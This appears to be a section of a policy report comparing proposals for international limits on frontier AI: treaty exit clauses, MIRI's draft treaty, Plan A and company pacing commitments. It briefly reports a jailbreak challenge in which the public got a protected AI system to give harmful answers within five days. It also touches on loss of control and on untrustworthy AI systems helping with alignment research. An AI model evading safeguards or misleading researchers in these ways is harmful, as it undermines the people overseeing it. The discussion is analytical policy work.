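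The NPT also began with a fixed term, in this case 25 years. Its text provided for a conference in 1995 at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it. The members chose to extend it indefinitely.

### How limits on AI could end

These endings matter for AI because hardly anyone who proposes a limit on its development wants the limit to be permanent. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) asks what should cause such a limit to be loosened. In the scenario, China and the members of NATO agree to cap the computing power used to train a model, while a few countries with much weaker AI industries stay out. No country can switch off another's chips, so a violator mainly risks its reputation. A relaxation condition, an agreed event or finding that loosens a restriction, would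 raise the cap in steps.

Finke surveyed existing treaties for models and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most of the relevant clauses cover a single country that wants to leave. The table shows most of the treaties surveyed. "Extraordinary events" are those that a country says threaten its supreme interests.

| Treaty | When a country may leave | Notice | Withdrawals |
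|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty** | From the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan |
| **Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| **Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty** | Extraordinary events | 6 months | United States |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Extraordinary events | 3 months | None |
| **Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons** | Extraordinary events | 12 months | None |
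| **Montreal Protocol** | After 4 years | 12 months | None |
| **Paris Agreement** | After 3 years | 12 months | United States, twice |

Finke gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but the treaty requires three. North Korea's case shows that a few weeks can matter. It gave notice in March 1993, negotiated with the United States, and suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and needed to wait only the remaining day.

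Finke rates possible relaxation conditions on four criteria. Accuracy is whether the condition reflects the real level of risk, even when companies are trying hard to satisfy it on paper. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom each state keeps, including a plausible way out. Precedent is whether similar clauses have worked before.

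| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No relaxation condition** | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| **Fixed term** | Low | High | Medium | High |
| **Withdrawal after extraordinary events** | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| **No AI-related incidents** | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| **A single global AI project** | Medium | High | Low | Low |
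| **Enough progress on safety and preparedness** | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| **Conditions to be specified later** | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed term is simple, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the term preparing to race. If ending the limit depends on having no incidents, someone who wants to keep it could cause one.

Progress on safety is the most accurate criterion, and a council of experts could judge it. The council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the limit. Governments might reject its estimate because they worry about different risks or are more or less cautious than the experts. A narrower question would be easier to answer but could miss the danger. For example, Finke describes a test in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers,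 and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. He considers a case in which a country outside the agreement has acquired enough chips to match the cap and begins to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so with a longer notice period, members might still have to obey the cap when the outsider was ready to start training. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements with exit clauses that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

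A notice period based on this calculation protects members from an outsider, but not from each other. A member that already has large data centres could use the four months to prepare a training run and start it the day the notice expired. The others would need enough warning to restart their own programmes, and the time that takes doesn't depend on how fast an outsider can build. The estimate may also understate how long an outsider would need, because training a leading model takes months even after the data centre is built.

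Overall, Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would use that time to work out relaxation conditions that cover loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The members would then have to approve them. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

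The ranking behind this recommendation puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. It rests on qualitative judgement, and placing sovereignty above verifiability is questionable. Finke assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and notes that the fear of nuclear war led them to accept intrusive inspections. Accepting them meant giving up some sovereignty to get verification. Verifiability also matters more when loss of reputation is the main penalty, because a country loses little reputation if nobody can show whether the condition for raising the cap has been met.

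The ranking might also differ between countries. Finke suggests that a state with a large lead can risk favouring accuracy over verifiability. A country that is behind has more reason to want a test it can check for itself, since it may suspect that the leader will declare AI safe just when the leader is ready to move ahead. The ranking doesn't really decide the recommendation, because Finke doesn't rate the option of specifying conditions later on accuracy or verifiability.

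A more practical weakness of the five-year term is that the limit would apparently lapse, as New START did, if the members could not agree on either conditions or an extension. A government that wanted to resume unrestricted development would then only have to block every proposal until the five years were up. Finke suggests that approval by some of the members could be enough to move to the next phase. Negotiators could go further and copy the NPT, letting a majority decide how long to extend the limit but not whether to end it. A government that expected to lose such a vote would probably insist on keeping its right to withdraw.

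## Complete proposals for agreements on advanced AI

Finke's five-year agreement is mostly a plan for how a limit on AI would end. Other authors have drafted whole agreements, from the body that would run them to the punishment for cheating. In these drafts, the features sometimes conflict. For example, publishing research makes cheating easier to spot but also helps anyone running a secret project.

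### Seven kinds of institution

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, sorts 49 proposals for new international AI bodies into seven models. The table's last column adds an existing body that does similar work.

| Model | Main task | Similar existing body |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientific consensus** | Establish what experts know | UN scientific panel on AI |
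| **Political consensus** | Help governments agree on norms | G7 and G20 |
| **Policy coordination** | Bring national rules into line | International Civil Aviation Organization |
| **Enforcement** | Uphold standards or restrictions | IAEA |
| **Emergency response** | Contain a crisis | World Health Organization, in epidemics |
| **Joint research** | Run projects together | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
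| **Sharing benefits** | Spread access to the technology | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries |

Without creating a new institution, governments can regulate at home and rely on the effects abroad, as with export controls on chips. They can also apply existing international law or give an existing body new duties. The reviewers warn that people who use decades-old organisations as models may underestimate how much states now prefer to extend existing institutions.

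The usual model for enforcing limits is the IAEA, which inspects its members and helps them use nuclear technology peacefully. An AI agency that did both would give weaker countries a reason to join, but it would have much less influence over the United States and China. If it left sanctions to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA does, either country could veto sanctions against itself.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

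The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the risk of losing control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The delay could last decades and would end only when researchers knew how to align such a system, or make it reliably pursue the goals people want it to have.

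The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They argue that the agreement must eventually cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if only the two countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

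The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Training DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times as many operations as the upper limit, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly five times as many. Anyone can download both models.

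To enforce this, members would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and send inspectors to watch how owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored building.

Suppose each chip under that allowance carries out 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed for low-precision work. Sixteen chips would pass the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week, so the owner could skip the approval process without attracting an inspector. Reaching the upper limit of 10²⁴ would take about two years, so the allowance protects that limit fairly well but barely protects the lower one.

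Better algorithms would make even the upper limit less effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls to a third every year. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, and those 16 chips could then do in a week what had taken them two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI systems more capable or undermine verification. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but consider this one unavoidable.

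The research ban is the hardest part to verify. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so governments could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors could also check that approved training runs used only methods from an agreed list. But two researchers can develop an idea on a whiteboard and leave nothing for an inspector to count. A state that expected others to cheat this way would have a strong reason to keep some of its own researchers working.

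Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could disrupt a dangerous project by "other means", presumably including sabotage or force. Possible conditions for ending the restrictions include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods work, but Scher and colleagues leave the details open.

They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI systems, that the United States would give up its lead, and that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. On the risk of abuse, they argue that racing is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence.

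Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends mostly on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more. Most put it lower, but a much smaller chance could still justify a lot of caution.

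### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published a less restrictive proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It is a story with policy papers attached, and its authors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. They want to delay superintelligence until 2040, and they think it would otherwise arrive in 2030.

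In the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while every other government follows its own interests. In 2029 the United States and China declare their computing infrastructure, and large-scale AI research stops for about six months while they negotiate. Training then resumes under joint rules. From the early 2030s companies build more capable systems under a ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans and set these systems to work on alignment. Around 2040, if the alignment work has succeeded, governments hand some powers to AI, including control of nuclear weapons.

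Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains the verification plan in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments would take control of new chips at the few factories that make them. They would trace existing chips through sales records and power use, and move them to data centres that each side's auditors could enter. The plan estimates that the governments would find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive.

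Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share. For every million chips in the world, 1.5% is 15,000, which is more than 900 times the largest unmonitored cluster in the MIRI draft. Plan A's safety margin therefore depends on how much progress a secret project could make with those chips, and the plan's research policy makes that progress harder to limit.

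MIRI would ban most frontier research, whereas Plan A would make it public. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, from the same team, proposes publishing nearly all code, experiments and algorithms immediately, while keeping the finished models locked in the data centres. Anyone could buy computing time there and run tests on the newest systems. Companies would gain little by racing to find a better algorithm, because their competitors would have it the same day.

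If a developer published its data, outside scientists, including those on the UN's AI panel, could use it to check the developer's safety claims. Publication would also partly avoid the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, since inspectors can't steal information that is already public.

The drawback of publication is that secret projects can also read what is published. The authors very roughly estimate that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under full publication, 47% if auditors released only edited reports, and 14% if researchers had to live inside the secure site. They still prefer publication because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Their main protection against leaks is to slow the discovery of new algorithms.

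To prevent theft of the models, the plan would cap the data leaving a research site at about one megabyte per second. Alexander writes that smuggling a model out would take decades, but at that speed a two-terabyte model would take only about 23 days. His figure fits only models of several hundred terabytes. The cap would have to work with the plan's public record of everything that leaves the site, which would force a thief to hide the model in ordinary traffic.

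### What happens if Plan A breaks down

Plan A relies on the threat of losing AI chips to hold the deal together. According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, an unofficial guide to the plan, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy its chips before they could be taken. In Mongolia, the roles would be reversed.

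The threat is credible in one respect, because a country about to lose its chips anyway gives up little by destroying them. But carrying it out would be ruinous. By the mid-2030s in the story, only 8% of Americans have paid work and the economy runs on AI, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Barrett's point that more severe punishments in treaties are usually less credible applies here. Neither government would end the deal over a minor violation, so each could probably get away with several. Penalties are the weakest feature of Plan A, mainly because its best-known threat is so extreme.

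Tom Davidson makes a related objection in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under the plan, software progress slows from about 2030 while companies keep adding chips. The world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then failed and the chips survived, AI research would restart with far more computing power. Under the assumptions of Gan's model, a hundredfold increase would make research ten times as fast.

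Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if growing quickly brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and the chips can be reliably destroyed. Even if each condition independently had an 80% chance of holding, there would be only about a 50% chance that all three held.

Plan A argues against simply halting AI development because a complete halt could plausibly collapse within about a decade and restart the race in worse conditions. MIRI's researchers doubt the part of the plan in which AI systems help to solve alignment, because the first systems clever enough to help may not be trustworthy, and people could accept a wrong answer from them. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the plan's best chance is to produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development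 down.

The choice between the two proposals therefore depends on how long a US-China deal would last and how much people could trust the AI systems they used for research. History offers some evidence on the first question, since New START lasted 15 years and the United States left the Iran nuclear deal after less than three. Nobody has good evidence on the second. In the comments on the announcement, a contributor to Plan A suggests a compromise of restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, which might gain 15 to 30 years. It would also leave much less built-up potential for sudden AI progress if the deal collapsed.

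Some critics reject both plans because they doubt the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the story implausible and doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger seriously, agrees that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose Plan A. A better inspection system would not make either plan worthwhile to these critics.

### Pacing by the companies

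AI companies have made more modest proposals. In July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

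The signatories asked for a way to slow down rather than for a slowdown itself, which explains how so many could agree but also means that none of them gave anything up by signing. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they acknowledged that no company was in a position to slow down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. These statements come from people facing the commitment problem, and they are better evidence that the problem is real than a payoff table is.

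In a June essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that recent models were already tools of strategic importance to nations. He also wrote that earlier, weaker measures were all that had seemed possible. In September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Altman promised OpenAI would match it.

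An embedded evaluator resembles the American inspectors who lived beside the missile factory in Votkinsk. The evaluator is on site every day, which makes it harder for the company to prepare for a visit. But the inspectors at Votkinsk worked for a rival government, and a treaty obliged Russia to admit them. A company that invites an evaluator can end the arrangement whenever it wants, unless a law or contract prevents it.

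Altman's promise makes the first step more likely to hold than Anthropic's old pledge to pause, which no other company had matched. The second step is harder. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may break competition law, so they would probably need a government's permission. They would also need a way to check each other's compliance, and providing it could be the evaluators' most valuable job.

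On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company could legally carry on even if an auditor found a serious problem.

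### The proposals side by side

| Feature | Agency like the IAEA | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A | Amodei's steps and the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standing body** | Permanent inspectorate | US-China council and a technical body | Joint US-China regulator | Company board committees and a promised federal overseer |
| **Fact-finding** | Agency's own analysts | Expert consensus on alignment before limits end | Public research records, open to outside tests | Embedded evaluators |
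| **Verification** | Inspections of declared sites | Chip tracking, inspectors and interviews | Audits covering about 98.5% of chips | Evaluators and outside auditors |
| **Phasing** | Powers can grow over time | Stages, starting with confidence-building | Halt in 2029, restart, pause in the mid-2030s | Three steps without dates |
| **Penalties** | Referral to the Security Council | Sanctions, then disruption | Destruction of chips | Loss of reputation |
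| **Exit** | Notice of withdrawal, as in the NPT | When alignment is solved, with details open | Handover to aligned AI around 2040 | At any time |
| **Weakest feature** | Penalties for the great powers | Verification of the research ban | Penalties | Penalties |

Penalties are the weakest feature in three of the four columns. They are also the only mechanism that Hoffman and colleagues associated with better results outside trade and finance. The weakness is probably deliberate, because the United States and China would have to write the penalties, and each would be the other's most likely target.

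Stronger inspections don't solve this. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, agrees that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but argues that it can't show why the state should keep accepting the rule as technology and leaders change. Friedman also doubts that any system can be "trustless", as Plan A intends, because each side still has to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes. The baseline inspections of missiles had the same weakness.

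### Whether nuclear arms control is a good model

All the government-level proposals borrow from nuclear arms control. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) calls this a category error. It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability. Countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories and skilled people.

This is a good objection to a treaty that tried to count AI systems, since a developer can copy a model in minutes. It is weaker against proposals that limit chips and training runs, because these are the inputs NIPP describes. Inspectors can count chips without deciding whether they are weapons.

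A more serious problem with the comparison is that the threshold for AI keeps falling. IAEA inspectors look for the loss of 8 kg of plutonium, an amount that is as dangerous now as it was decades ago. If bomb designers had improved as fast as AI researchers do, by the estimate Scher and colleagues cite, the critical amount would have fallen to 2.7 kg after one year and 0.9 kg after two. Inspectors would have needed new equipment almost every year, and would soon have had to search places that hold only small amounts of nuclear material, such as hospitals.

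Many ordinary businesses depend on AI chips, so a limit that stops a dangerous training run may also delay a drug or a better translation tool. The nuclear cases are still useful examples of how rivals can inspect each other without trust. But they are a poor guide to how often the rules would need to change, and the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is a better model for that.

### Who would gain

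A limit on AI could lock in the advantage of the countries that lead today. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China start as the only members of the council. In Plan A, other countries become what Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and in return they get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. The NPT also has two classes of member, and India never joined. Most countries couldn't build frontier AI soon without American or Chinese help, so they have little power to refuse now. They could have more if algorithms continue to need less computing power.

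The effect between the two leaders is the opposite. NIPP argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and advanced chips, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else while it tries to speed up. Plan A agrees that China would benefit from what amounts to an enforced tie, and counts this as a reason to expect China to accept. The same argument makes a deal harder to sell in Washington.

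The leading companies would lose too, because full publication would reveal the algorithms that set them apart. Plan A predicts that they would strongly oppose it. The Montreal Protocol's payments went to poorer countries, but an AI agreement would have to win over the leading country and companies. In return, they would mainly get a lower risk of disaster, which they would value highly only if they believed the risk was real.

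### Two governments that want to win

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) quotes the official American strategy of 2025, which describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The Associated Press reported that Trump promised never to "stifle" AI in late September 2026, days after he and Xi Jinping announced their AI dialogue. Their talks in November produced statements about guardrails and human control, but no limit on what either country may build.

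China's public language is more cooperative. CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University, writes that the two countries should work together to develop and govern AI. But China is also trying to create its own international AI institutions, according to Tanner and colleagues, and it could want them for influence as much as for safety. The Chinese government has not offered to cap its own training runs.

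Kyle Chan at Brookings thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely soon, and he seems to be right. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their own proposed agreement does not yet exist. The company proposals, which require the least, are the only ones that anyone has begun to carry out.

Time is also a problem. *International AI Institutions* cites Roberts's point that almost two decades of international scientific assessments came before the UN's climate panel. Plan A needs its agreement by 2029. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready within one or two years, but on an estimate Ansari cites, metering built into new chips would take longer than that. Friedman notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet.

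### Preparing before a crisis

The best reply to these objections is that political will can change faster than institutions can. Alexander borrows the economist Milton Friedman's idea that real change happens in a crisis, and that the people who have a plan ready shape it. The partial test ban fits this idea, because the United States and Britain had proposed it before the Cuban missile crisis changed the politics.

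A crisis can also push governments away from an agreement. If an AI system helped one country win a battle, its rival would probably speed up its own AI development. Preparation is still worthwhile, because governments give up far less by preparing than by pausing, and they can still choose between pausing and continuing later. Scher and colleagues warn that if governments wait, chips will spread and some governments may build secret data centres. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would also have to control its use, which is more intrusive than controlling training.

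Some of the preparation can start inside the existing US-China dialogue. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use it to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that rivalry over chips, talent and military uses makes any such talks vulnerable to suspicion about access and intent. Unofficial talks are less vulnerable to this suspicion. Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds since 2019 and published three reports on what each side means by common AI terms. Officials who can't yet agree on what counts as an incident could start from those reports.

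Governments could also begin with a narrow agreement, like the early stages of the MIRI draft, which cover transparency and confidence-building. A joint test of monitoring equipment at one data centre in each country would show whether the equipment works and what secrets it reveals, without requiring either country to slow its AI development. Companies could try the same equipment on each other sooner, since Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to admit outsiders.

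Governments that start small risk stopping there, as they have so far with the Biological Weapons Convention. IAEA inspections did expand, perhaps because the agency already had inspectors on the ground, and their failures showed governments which powers the inspectors lacked. A first agreement on AI would be more likely to grow if it included even a few inspections and a date for reviewing them.
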